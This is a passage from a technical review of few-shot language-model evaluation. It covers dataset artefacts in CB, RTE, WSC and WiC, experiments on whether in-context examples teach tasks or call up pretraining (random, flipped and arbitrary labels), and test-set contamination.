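| GPT-2 | 47.7 | 73.2 |

RoBERTa got about 33 fewer answers right than ALBERT on RTE but only one fewer on CB. GPT-2 did no better than guessing on RTE but got almost three quarters of the CB items right, where always choosing the most common label would get about half right. A high CB score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the kind of inference RTE requires.

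The two datasets also treat disagreement differently. CB's annotators rated how certain the speaker was on a seven-point scale, and Wang and colleagues kept only items on which more than 80% of annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the hard cases. It probably also contributes to the shortage of neutral items, since annotators who are unsure what a speaker believes tend to choose different labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) note in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that some researchers would rather keep such disagreement as information than remove it as noise.

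A model may also find the right label without comparing the two texts. People who have to write false hypotheses may often use words like "never" or "nobody", and a model can learn to answer not_entailment whenever one of them appears. Researchers check for this by training a model on the hypotheses alone. It is impossible to tell from "The ferries ran on Sunday" whether an unseen premise supports it, so a model without the premises should do no better than always giving the most common label. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, cite earlier studies that used this check and found artefacts, accidental patterns that reveal the label, in several entailment datasets.

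CB is less exposed to this problem because nobody wrote its hypotheses separately. But its premises contain strong cues. "I don't think" usually means that the speaker believes the opposite of what follows, so a model could answer "contradiction" from those three words alone. That is a shortcut, but understanding such phrases is also a large part of what CB tests.

A model needs examples to learn a dataset's quirks, so artefacts probably inflate its score less when it trains on 32 RTE examples than when it trains on all 2,490. This doesn't hold if the model has already trained on another entailment dataset with the same quirks. EFL, for example, trains on MNLI first, and MNLI may share RTE's quirks.

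### Coreference

Winograd items come in pairs that differ in a word or short phrase. If we change "needed" to "offered" in "Lena thanked Ruth for the loan because she had needed the money", "she" refers to Ruth instead of Lena. The other words stay the same, so a model should need some understanding of loans to get both right.

A researcher can pose such an item as a yes-or-no question (does "she" refer to Ruth?) or as a fill-in question. GPT-3 and PET both used the fill-in form. One of PET's patterns adds "The pronoun '\*she\*' refers to" and a blank after the sentence. FewGLUE includes only positive training items because a negative one doesn't give the correct noun for the blank.

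This format creates another problem. PET uses one blank per token, so the number of blanks could reveal whether the answer is "Lena" or "the ferry company". Schick and Schütze therefore added up to three extra blanks at random during training, which the model had to learn to mark as empty.

In the fill-in format, anything other than the marked noun counts as the answer "false", so a model that filled every blank with nonsense would score 65.1% on the test set. GPT-3's 80.1 and PET's 88.4 are well above this, but the smaller GPT-3 models' validation scores of 49 to 62 don't show any ability to resolve pronouns.

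The choice of format can change a WSC score as much as a better model does. When RoBERTa came out in 2019, the best WSC score on the SuperGLUE leaderboard rose from 64% to 89%. RoBERTa's developers had also changed the format, from a yes-or-no question to a choice between the nouns in the sentence. Liu, Huang and colleagues separated the two changes in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020) by testing six formats with the same model. For each format, they trained RoBERTa 60 times on the full WSC training set, with randomly chosen settings. The test scores are for an ensemble of the five best runs, and the standard deviations are for validation accuracy across all 60.

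| Format | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no, from the model's internal representations of the pronoun and the noun (the original SuperGLUE format) | 80 | 4 |
| Yes or no, with the noun put in place of the pronoun | 67 | 5 |
| Same training, but at test time the model picks the noun with the highest score | 86 | 6 |
| Training on all the nouns, each scored separately | 77 | 8 |
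| Training on all the nouns, scored against each other | 77 | 7 |
| A blank in place of the pronoun, filled with one of the nouns (RoBERTa's format) | 86 | 2 |

The second and third rows differ only in how the model answers, and the score is 19 points higher in the third. When the model has to pick a noun, it can get an item right by ruling out the other nouns. SuperGLUE marks only one noun per item, so Liu and colleagues used a separate program to find the rest. They regard the resulting gains as irrelevant to the purpose of WSC, and suggest that benchmark developers either supply all the candidate nouns or forbid their use.

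The test set has only 146 items, which makes the standard error of each score about three points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The validation results show the effect of the format more clearly. Going from the original format to RoBERTa's raised accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. The same change raised accuracy by six points on the test set, where only the best runs count. Good settings can apparently make up for much of a poor format, but someone with 32 examples is unlikely to find them. RoBERTa's format gave by far the steadiest results, although BERT did not become steadier with it. Like PET, this format reuses the fill-in-the-blank ability from pretraining, which may help explain why PET did well on WSC without any tuning.

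### Artefacts in Winograd items

Writers of Winograd items try to avoid sentences that a model could solve from word associations. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going fast. A model can tell that "it" is the racecar just by associating racecars with speed, without using the rest of the sentence. Such associations are hard to rule out. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that anyone who claims that two words don't occur together unusually often has to say in which collection of texts.

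Elazar and colleagues looked for artefacts by removing parts of the sentences. One version removed both nouns, and another kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because she had needed the money", which isn't enough to tell who "she" is. They also introduced a stricter score that gives a point only if the model gets both sentences of a pair right. Random guessing would do this 25% of the time. Their model was RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande, a set of about 41,000 crowdsourced Winograd-style sentences.

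| | WSC, single sentences | WSC, pairs | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full sentences | 89.7 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Both nouns removed | 60.7 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The WSC sentences clearly still contain clues to the answers when the nouns are removed. But the model got twice as many pairs right with the full sentences, so these clues explain only part of its success. The sentences are the 273 original WSC items, which supplied much of SuperGLUE's training and validation data. SuperGLUE's test items come from fiction books and from WSC's creators.

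Elazar and colleagues then tested models that had seen no Winograd training examples. They put the right noun in place of the pronoun and had the model choose between the two words that distinguish the pair. ALBERT, in the size PET uses, got 78.8% of the WSC sentences and 57.6% of the pairs right. On WinoGrande, it got 58.7% of the sentences right but only 20.8% of the pairs, less than the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the model's performance is random.

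Their figures don't support this conclusion. If 58.7% of the sentences and 20.8% of the pairs are right, then both sentences are wrong in only 3.5% of the pairs, and exactly one is right in the remaining 75.7%. Random guessing would get both wrong as often as both right. ALBERT usually preferred the same word in both sentences, which guarantees one right answer and one wrong one. When its choice changed, it got both sentences right about six times out of seven. This shows a strong bias towards particular words and some sensitivity to the sentence.

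Elazar and colleagues argue more convincingly that a model trained on 41,000 sentences can learn many of the facts a commonsense test is supposed to check, such as that steel is hard. They think training examples should teach only the format of the task, and note that GPT-3's few dozen examples fit this idea. On this view, 32 examples make a better test of commonsense knowledge than the full training set.

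Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, had several models answer 200 WSC items and inspected every item that at least one model got wrong. They removed five as badly written and found none with a wrong label, though this method misses any faulty item on which all the models agree with the official answer. In one remaining item, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models they tested in January 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

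A perfect WSC score would not show that a model can resolve pronouns in general. In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada (2024) found that models with strong WSC scores did relatively poorly on some pronouns that people consider easier, taken from OntoNotes, a collection of ordinary annotated texts. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) adds that coreference datasets define coreference differently and rank the same models differently.

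### Word sense

WiC requires the model to judge whether two uses of a word share a sense, without identifying the sense, so the right answer depends on how finely meanings are divided. In "The school hired two teachers" and "The school burned down", the word refers first to an institution and then to a building. One dictionary may list these as two senses and another as one, and the question doesn't indicate which to follow. People agree with WiC's official answers only about 80% of the time. T5, which was trained on all 5,428 examples, scored 76.9%, so it had little room to improve.

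On the test set, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, PET 50.7% and iPET 49.3%. Guessing on 1,400 items gives 50% with a standard error of 1.3 points, so none of the three showed any sign of having learned the task. GPT-3 scored higher on the validation set, at 55.3%, possibly because its developers had compared prompts on that set.

Brown and colleagues suspected that the problem was that GPT-3 processes text from left to right. Such a model processes the first snippet without access to the second, which makes the two harder to compare. GPT-2 works the same way, and its poor RTE score with PET fits this explanation. But processing direction can't fully explain the problem, because ALBERT processes text in both directions and did no better on WiC.

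Poor prompt wording doesn't explain the failure either. PET pooled three quite different patterns. One asks whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. Another imitates a dictionary entry, in which the model labels the second snippet "b" if it is another example of the first sense and "2" if it shows a new sense. GPT-3 used yet another prompt. When Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of other settings with ADAPET, the best reached only 54.1%.

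Changing the pretrained model made a much bigger difference. In FewNLU's tests with 64 labels, PET scored 53.9% on the validation set with ALBERT and 67.2% with DeBERTa. Even with 32 labels, DeBERTa reached 61.7%, almost eight points more than ALBERT with 64. The 2020 results therefore show only that 32 examples were too few for that year's models to learn WiC.

Unclear sense boundaries probably account for much of what remains. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on two new WiC-style datasets, because models may have seen the original items during pretraining. One dataset has 20 words with broad, clearly distinct senses, such as the two meanings of "bank". The other has 924 words with the finer senses of WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words. Half of the prompts included a list of the word's possible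 senses. These are the average accuracies:

| Dataset | Without a sense list | With a sense list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broad senses | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Broad senses, with an explanation before the answer | 78.5 | 84.9 |
| Fine senses | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Fine senses, with an explanation before the answer | 66.8 | 71.4 |

A sense list raised scores by four to six points in every case. Zhou and colleagues point out that the list also contains information about the word, so not all of the gain comes from clearer boundaries between senses. Explanations helped only with broad senses. With fine senses, a model that has to explain its answer may draw distinctions that the dictionary doesn't make.

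The models' errors were skewed in the same way. On the broad senses, when they had no list of senses and did not explain their answers first, they recognised 94.0% of the pairs with different senses but only 55.8% of the pairs with the same sense. They could identify the senses well enough, since they chose the right one from a list 92.7% of the time when they were given a single sentence and explained their choice first.

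Zhou and colleagues also had people review 140 supposed errors on the fine senses. The reviewers found that the model had misunderstood the word in 19 cases, and they sided with the model in 76. If they sided with it at the same rate across all the errors, the models' accuracy would rise from about 67% to about 85%. The higher figure is probably too generous, because nobody checked the answers that counted as correct, and some of those might be wrong by the same standard. The reviewers also read the model's explanation before judging its answer, which may have swayed them. Even so, many WiC errors seem to be disagreements about where one sense ends and another begins.

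### What still separates current models

WSC is now of little use for comparing models. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), researchers reported scores above 90% as early as 2019, and items like the one about the pen and the coffee are too few to rank models reliably. RTE left little room for improvement by 2020, when a fully trained T5 scored 92.5% and people 93.6%. WiC-style questions still produce a wide range of scores. When Zhou and colleagues gave their six models no sense list and asked for an explanation before the answer, the models scored between 56.2% and 75.2% on the fine senses. The larger model in each family scored higher, so the test does detect differences in ability. It would be less useful for comparing two models that both score around 80%, because people also disagree with the official answers about 20% of the time.

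Full word sense disambiguation avoids part of this problem by giving the model one word in context and a list of senses to choose from. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on 4,861 such items. Most of them work for Glite, a company that is building a dictionary for language learners. Always choosing the sense that WordNet lists first scores 61.6%. These are some of the results, mostly from runs in mid-2026:

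| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.2 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0 |

The test clearly separates small models from large ones, but paired comparisons found no significant differences among the top three after correcting for the number of comparisons. Prompt format matters far less than it did for WSC. For models compared with the same amount of reasoning, adding surrounding sentences and synonyms to a bare prompt raised scores by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Listing the senses in random order instead of by frequency lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points.

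Label quality made a much larger difference. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% on the original labels, 91.8% after another group had corrected them, and 95.6% after Philippov and colleagues' corrections. Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to find suspicious labels, which could have favoured that model. But three lexicographers made the final decisions, and Claude Fable 5, which came out after the suspicious labels were selected, gained almost as much from the last round of corrections (3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5).

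The lexicographers often disagreed too. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 suspicious items. When Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into the broader ones of Glite's dictionary, full agreement rose to 63.1%, and the top three models scored between 98.6% and 98.7% on the whole test. Public sense lists from other groups also raised agreement and accuracy, but by less.

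## Whether the examples teach the task or call up earlier learning

A model can do well on RTE with 32 examples without learning anything about entailment from them. It may have learned during pretraining to check one text against another, and use the examples only to recognise which skill the researcher wants and in what format. Alternatively, it may learn the task in the usual sense, by working out from the examples which items go with which label.

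Brown and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the pretraining data contains examples just like the test items. Further along, the pretraining data contains the same task in another format, or the model adapts a general skill to a particular style. At the other end, the model learns a skill entirely from the examples in the prompt. They think the model must learn translation during pretraining, but probably learns to unscramble words from the examples.

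Recognition amounts to choosing among tasks that the model already knows:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, task)

P(task) is the probability the model assigns to a task before any examples, and each example multiplies this by the probability of its label yᵢ under that task. Suppose the model has learned 1,000 equally likely tasks. The right one gives each label in the prompt a probability of 0.9, and all the others give it 0.5. The right task then has a probability of 10% after 8 examples, 54% after 12 and 92% after 16. Further examples hardly help because the right task already has most of the probability.

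*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that a model can learn tasks efficiently from examples in its input if its pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks. In this analysis, the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it. The proof depends on assumptions about the pretraining text, so it shows only how in-context learning could work. Experiments are needed to find out how far real models work that way.

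The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | The model recognises the task | The model learns the rule from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Well above guessing, if the prompt is clear | Close to guessing |
| More examples | Early gains, then almost none | Continuing gains |
| Random labels | Little loss | Falls towards guessing |
| Flipped labels (every "yes" becomes "no" and vice versa) | The usual answers | The flipped answers |
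| Arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar" | Falls towards guessing | Little loss |

### Scores with and without examples

The most direct test is to take the examples away. Schick and Schütze did this with PET, using the same patterns and the same ALBERT model but no labelled examples. They also fine-tuned ALBERT on the 32 examples in the ordinary way, without patterns. These are the validation scores:

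| Task | Patterns, no examples | Examples, no patterns | PET (both) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CB (accuracy / macro-F1) | 33.5 / 23.1 | 60.7 / 42.5 | 85.1 / 59.4 |
| RTE | 55.0 | 50.2 | 69.8 |
| MultiRC (exact match / F1) | 3.9 / 60.3 | 4.3 / 49.8 | 37.9 / 77.3 |
| **Average of these three** | **38.5** | **43.0** | **66.6** |
| COPA | 72.5 | – | 95.0 |
| WSC | 59.9 | – | 80.1 |
| ReCoRD (accuracy / F1) | 84.7 / 85.4 | – | 86.0 / 86.5 |

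On the first three tasks, neither the patterns nor the examples achieve much alone, but together they raise the average by more than 20 points. On ReCoRD, by contrast, the items are already fill-in-the-blank texts and ALBERT does nearly as well without any examples, so PET's score there gives almost no evidence about learning from 32 examples.

A large gain doesn't prove that the model learned a new rule. On CB, ALBERT without examples scored well below the roughly 50% it would get by always choosing the most common label. It may have told the items apart but favoured the wrong word, such as "maybe". A few examples could correct that bias without teaching it anything about entailment. Training PET on randomly labelled examples would help separate these explanations, but Schick and Schütze don't report such a test.

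In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned models with and without a prompt on training sets of different sizes. Adding a prompt often helped as much as adding hundreds of labelled examples. PET's patterns are prompts of this kind, so its training on 32 examples starts from a point that ordinary fine-tuning would need far more data to reach.

GPT-3's gains from 1 to 32 examples were much smaller than PET's. Brown and colleagues compare GPT-3's average gain from one example to eight with the roughly 2.5-point gap between two versions of BERT, one of which had trained on about 500,000 extra labelled examples from other datasets.

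Outside SuperGLUE, some tasks show hardly any gain from examples and others depend on them almost entirely. The last column uses between 15 and 100 examples for most tasks:

| GPT-3's accuracy | No examples | One | Many |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
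| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with its letters rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Reversing a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 seems to learn the word puzzles from the examples, because it can rarely solve them without any and they are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. But a single example raised accuracy on the puzzles with inserted symbols from 8.3% to 45.4%. One example can hardly teach the skill, though it can show what the instruction means. The further rise to 67.2% with 100 examples looks more like learning.

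A zero-shot score can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the task. GPT-3's 0.0% on WiC must come from the answer format or the scoring method, since always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. If we subtracted that 0.0% from the few-shot score to measure what the examples taught, we would mistake a correction of the format for learning about word senses.

### Misleading prompts

If a model understood its prompt as an instruction, it should learn more slowly with a prompt that described the wrong task. Webson and Pavlick tested this on entailment in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022), using more than 30 prompts, some sensible, some irrelevant and some deliberately misleading. A misleading prompt for RTE, an entailment dataset, might be a question about whether the premise is grammatical. The models learned about as fast with many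 of the bad prompts as with the good ones.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, take this as partial evidence that instructions only call up an ability the model already has. The result also fits the opposite view, because a model that answers correctly when the prompt describes the wrong task must have got the right task from somewhere, most obviously from the examples. Given this result, a model's success with a sensible prompt does not show that it understood the prompt.

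Scores can depend heavily on a prompt's form even if they depend little on whether it describes the task correctly. In the FewNLU tests, scores for ordinary RTE patterns differed by up to 19 points. Gao and colleagues also found that replacing the label words can lower performance in fine-tuning.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested whether in-context learning needs correct labels. They compared models given no examples, 16 examples with correct labels, and the same 16 examples with labels chosen at random. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using each both to predict the label from the text and to predict the text from the label. They used 26 datasets and five draws of examples, but to save money they tested GPT-3 on only six datasets, including RTE and COPA, with three draws.

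Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks, so the models kept most of the gain from having examples.

With two labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. In three of four cases, the models kept 92% to 100% of the gain from correctly labelled examples. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, accuracy fell by nearly 10 points but was better than with no examples. Scores also rose little after eight examples, as the recognition account predicts.

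They then changed other parts of the examples to find out what the models were using:

- **Input texts.** Replacing them with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases.
- **Label words.** Random English words in their place cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text.
- **Pairing.** Texts without labels, or labels without texts, were about as bad as no examples, or worse.

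Min and colleagues conclude that their models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples, but did if it includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

Models that used the labels could also produce this result, so it doesn't show that they ignored them. Suppose a model considers two rules, the usual one and its reverse, and each rule gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.9. Each correct label multiplies the odds of the usual rule over its reverse by nine, and each wrong label divides them by nine. If half of the labels are wrong, these effects cancel out, and a model that took every label into account would still favor the usual rule, as it did at the start. Random labels are therefore a weak test of whether models use the labels, and flipped labels are a stronger one because they consistently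 support another rule.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with open models of 7 to 70 billion weights, using every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit. They raise four objections to the earlier conclusion:

1. Accuracy hides changes in confidence.
2. Random labels do more damage in longer prompts, and Min and colleagues mostly used 16 examples.
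3. Larger models react more strongly, and only one of the earlier models had more than 20 billion weights.
4. A model that is close to guessing on a task has little to lose.

The fourth objection matters especially for entailment. Most of the models Kossen and colleagues tested did little or no better than guessing on RTE even with correct labels, so random labels barely affected them. For the largest, LLaMa-2-70B, random labels lowered the average log probability of the right label by 0.22, so the label's typical probability fell by about a fifth. On film reviews, the log probability fell by 0.51 and the typical probability by about two fifths. When a model did better than guessing with correct labels, it almost always did worse with random ones.

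Min and colleagues acknowledge that the loss varies by dataset, with the largest, nearly 14 points, on financial news. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversing the labels lowers classification scores substantially. So the labels add little for some models and tasks, but this isn't true of in-context learning in general.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used 16 examples per label, or 32 in total for RTE. They drew new examples for every test item, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the original labels, so accuracy below 50% means the model follows the flipped labels.

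When all the labels in the examples were flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31%. Small models changed their answers little, and GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". On RTE, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights then did no better than guessing, but the largest version did much better. Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for programming, scored over 80%. These scores come from only 100 items and have standard errors of four to five points, but that is small enough to tell 80% from guessing.

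They conclude that only large models can override earlier learning. But they count GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, as a small model because it behaves like one, which makes the argument partly circular. Size can't be the only factor, and differences in training probably matter too.

Later work also found such effects in much smaller models. Kossen and colleagues found that several models with 7 to 70 billion weights learned flipped labels to some extent. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the same for two models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, on tasks such as detecting hate speech. They did only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones, but much worse when every label was wrong. We would expect this from a model that uses the labels but starts with a strong preference for the usual rule.

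Even large models don't follow flipped labels completely. Kossen and colleagues found that the models' predictions remained less confident with flipped labels than with normal ones, and that this gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. Explaining the flip in the prompt helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples.

This is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of evidence. Suppose a model initially treats the flipped rule as 10,000 times less likely than the usual one. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each flipped example multiplies its odds by nine, so five examples should be enough to make the flipped rule more likely, but real models are still unsure after dozens.

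The order of the examples shouldn't matter to such a reasoner either. Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels partway through the prompt, or the other way round. Once the prompt contained equal numbers of each kind of example, the models' predictions tended to follow whichever labelling came last.

Fine-tuning seems better than in-context learning at overriding what a model learned earlier. Bornschein and colleagues flipped the labels of a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In-context learning did very poorly, while fine-tuned models did significantly better, especially when their training inputs also included examples. This is only one task, but the result is consistent with PET's larger gains from its 32 examples.

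Instruction tuning, which continues a model's training on many tasks phrased as instructions, has mixed effects. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM, so it was better at linking new labels to items. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when the labels were flipped, so the Flan-PaLM models were worse than PaLM at giving up the labels' usual meanings. A current instruction-tuned model may therefore do well on RTE with 32 examples while relying on them less than an older model did.

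A model can also recognize a task and learn it from the examples at the same time. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links recognition and learning to different attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. Its experiments include switching off each kind of head while the prompt contains flipped labels. If the two processes are separate, asking how much each contributes to a score makes more sense than asking which one a model uses.

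### Tasks the model can't already know

Flipped and arbitrary labels change the names of the answers but not the distinction between them. A model that answers RTE correctly with the labels "foo" and "bar" has learned from the examples that "foo" means entailment, but it may have learned what entailment is long before it saw them.

To test whether models can learn a new distinction, Kossen and colleagues collected private messages between two of the researchers and had models identify who wrote each one. The models can't have known how these two people write to each other, though they may have known about identifying authors in general. Every model except the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B did better than chance, and the LLaMa-2 models improved as they saw more examples. This is good evidence that in-context learning can go beyond recognising a task learned earlier. However, it comes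 from one task with two authors, and a few favourite words or punctuation habits might be enough to tell them apart.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but that its practical reach is limited. The experiments in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* cover four models and nine families of formal tasks, with 0 to 100 examples and 1.89 million predictions per model. Formal tasks follow exact rules, such as deciding whether a string of symbols has a certain structure, so a researcher can generate as many new items as necessary.

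De Wynter found that accuracy rose steadily with more examples, which fits learning the task better than recalling it. With many examples, the choice of model and the style of the prompt made little difference. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt and were sensitive to changes in the distribution of the items, particularly when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also did well on some tasks and badly on others that were formally similar. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning isn't a robust way to learn tasks in general.

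The formal tasks are a cleaner test of learning than RTE, but they measure a different ability. RTE requires knowing what the words mean, which nobody can learn from 32 examples alone. A fair test can therefore only show whether earlier learning included the task itself. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) find that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

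### Copies of test items in the training text

The simplest form of earlier learning is having seen the test items. GPT-3's training text comes largely from the web, where many of the datasets are public. OpenAI tried to remove overlapping passages before training, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Brown and colleagues therefore divided the test items afterwards. An item counted as overlapping if it shared a run of 13 words with any training document, or 9 words for COPA. They then compared GPT-3's accuracy on the two groups:

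| Task | Overlapping items | Accuracy, overlapping | Accuracy, others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 21 of 277 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| CB | 4 of 56 | 100.0 | 78.8 |
| WSC | 42 of 104 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| WiC | 49 of 638 | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| COPA | 3 of 100 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| BoolQ | 1,955 of 3,270 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| ReCoRD | 6,110 of 10,000 | 90.3 | 88.2 |

On RTE, leaving out the overlapping items doesn't change the score. On WSC, GPT-3 did worse on the items it might have seen, but the difference of 5.2 points has a standard error of 8.5. On ReCoRD, it scored 2.1 points higher on the overlapping items, a difference of more than three standard errors. GPT-3 may have remembered some of the news articles, or the overlapping items may be easier. Leaving them out lowers the ReCoRD score by only 1.3 points.

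Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's training text contained 132 of the 273 items in the original Winograd collection, though in another format. GPT-3 scored 90.2% on those items and 86.2% on the rest, a difference of about one standard error.

The scores in this analysis come from a new set of random draws, so they differ slightly from the published ones. On WiC, GPT-3 scored 51.4% instead of the published 55.3%, so luck may explain much of its apparent advantage over guessing on the validation set.

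Checking test items for overlap with the training text often produces false positives. In several reading comprehension datasets, it flagged items because the training text contained the passages, even though it did not contain the questions or answers. The check also misses reworded copies. The items without overlap may differ in difficulty from the others, which could hide an effect of memorisation, although Brown and colleagues think this unlikely because so many of the score differences were close to zero.

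### Labelled examples in earlier training

A model may also have trained on other labelled examples of the same task. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, point out that a test is then no longer few-shot, even if every test item is new. The extra labels also break the conditions for true few-shot learning, even if the researcher doesn't know about them. OpenAI's overlap analysis checked for copies of test items, so it can't rule out this kind of training.

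Instruction tuning makes task contamination much more likely, because its training data consists of tasks with answers. Li and Flanigan searched the tuning data of Vicuna, a version of the open model LLaMA trained on ChatGPT conversations, and found 33 examples of RTE. A test that puts 32 RTE examples in Vicuna's prompt therefore measures its performance after 65 examples.

Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE, which Li and Flanigan take as a sign that even a few examples can help. But Vicuna also scored 10.3 points higher on StrategyQA, a question-answering dataset for which they found no examples, and 23.2 points lower on CB. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the 33 examples from the effect of the rest of the tuning.

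Li and Flanigan also asked models to produce training examples for each task. Later versions of GPT-3 could do this for RTE and CB, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could do it for all nine older datasets, including COPA, WiC and BoolQ. The original GPT-3 couldn't follow such requests, so the method can't be used to assess the 2020 results. Li and Flanigan accept any example of the task as evidence, even if it doesn't match a real one. This is weaker evidence than an exact copy, because a capable model might make up an example from a general description of entailment.

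Their main evidence is a comparison of datasets released before and after each model's training data ended. They tested 192 combinations of 12 models and 16 classification datasets. The dataset was released before the model's training data ended in 136 of these, and after in 56. The models were significantly more likely on the older datasets to beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

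Li and Flanigan excluded five of the newer combinations in which the model could produce examples of the task, leaving 51 that showed no sign of contamination. A model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51, whether or not the prompt included examples.

The newer datasets might simply be harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and found that the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models was unrelated to a dataset's release date. This is a reasonable check, though a task can be easy for a fine-tuned model and still hard to do from a prompt.

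A bigger problem is that 28 of the 51 combinations come from the four models with the oldest training data, because a dataset is more likely to be newer than an old model's training data. The open models in the study also stayed close to the majority baseline on the older datasets, where contamination was possible, so their failure on new datasets may show only that they were weak.

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's models. Between two successive versions, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have helped with both. Li and Flanigan's study gives reason to suspect high scores from closed models on old datasets like RTE, but it doesn't show how much of any score comes from contamination.

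### Which controls work

The easiest control is to report the score without examples, with the same model and prompt. That score can be low for trivial reasons, such as the model not having seen the answer format, so a better baseline keeps the examples but gives them random labels. The examples still show the possible answers and the kind of text, but their labels carry no information about the rule. The difference between this score and the score with correct labels estimates what the labels contribute, and measuring it needs no extra labelled data. It can underestimate how much the model uses the correct labels, because a model that already strongly favours the usual rule may score well without them.

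Flipped labels deal with that case. If a model reverses most of its answers after 32 flipped examples, the labels clearly affect it. If it doesn't, it may still be able to learn a rule that doesn't contradict its earlier learning. Arbitrary labels are fairer in this respect. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones but faster than flipped ones, and swapping "A" and "B" made little difference.

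These three controls work with any dataset, including RTE, and don't require access to the training data. They show whether the examples affect the answers, but not where the model learned the distinction it applies.

New test items rule out memorised answers, but a model that has trained on thousands of RTE examples will still have an advantage on a new entailment item because the task is the same. Ruling out task contamination requires either a task with a new rule, as in the test with private messages, or a model whose training data can be inspected. Even a search of that data can miss examples in an unfamiliar format.

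New datasets may also not stay unseen for long. Li and Flanigan describe a dataset on US central bank statements that its creators tested on GPT-3 before publishing. Later versions of GPT-3 did remarkably well on it, possibly because OpenAI had used the creators' queries to update its models. Researchers who want a dataset to remain a valid control therefore have to keep it off other people's servers as well as the web, so they can test only models they can run locally.

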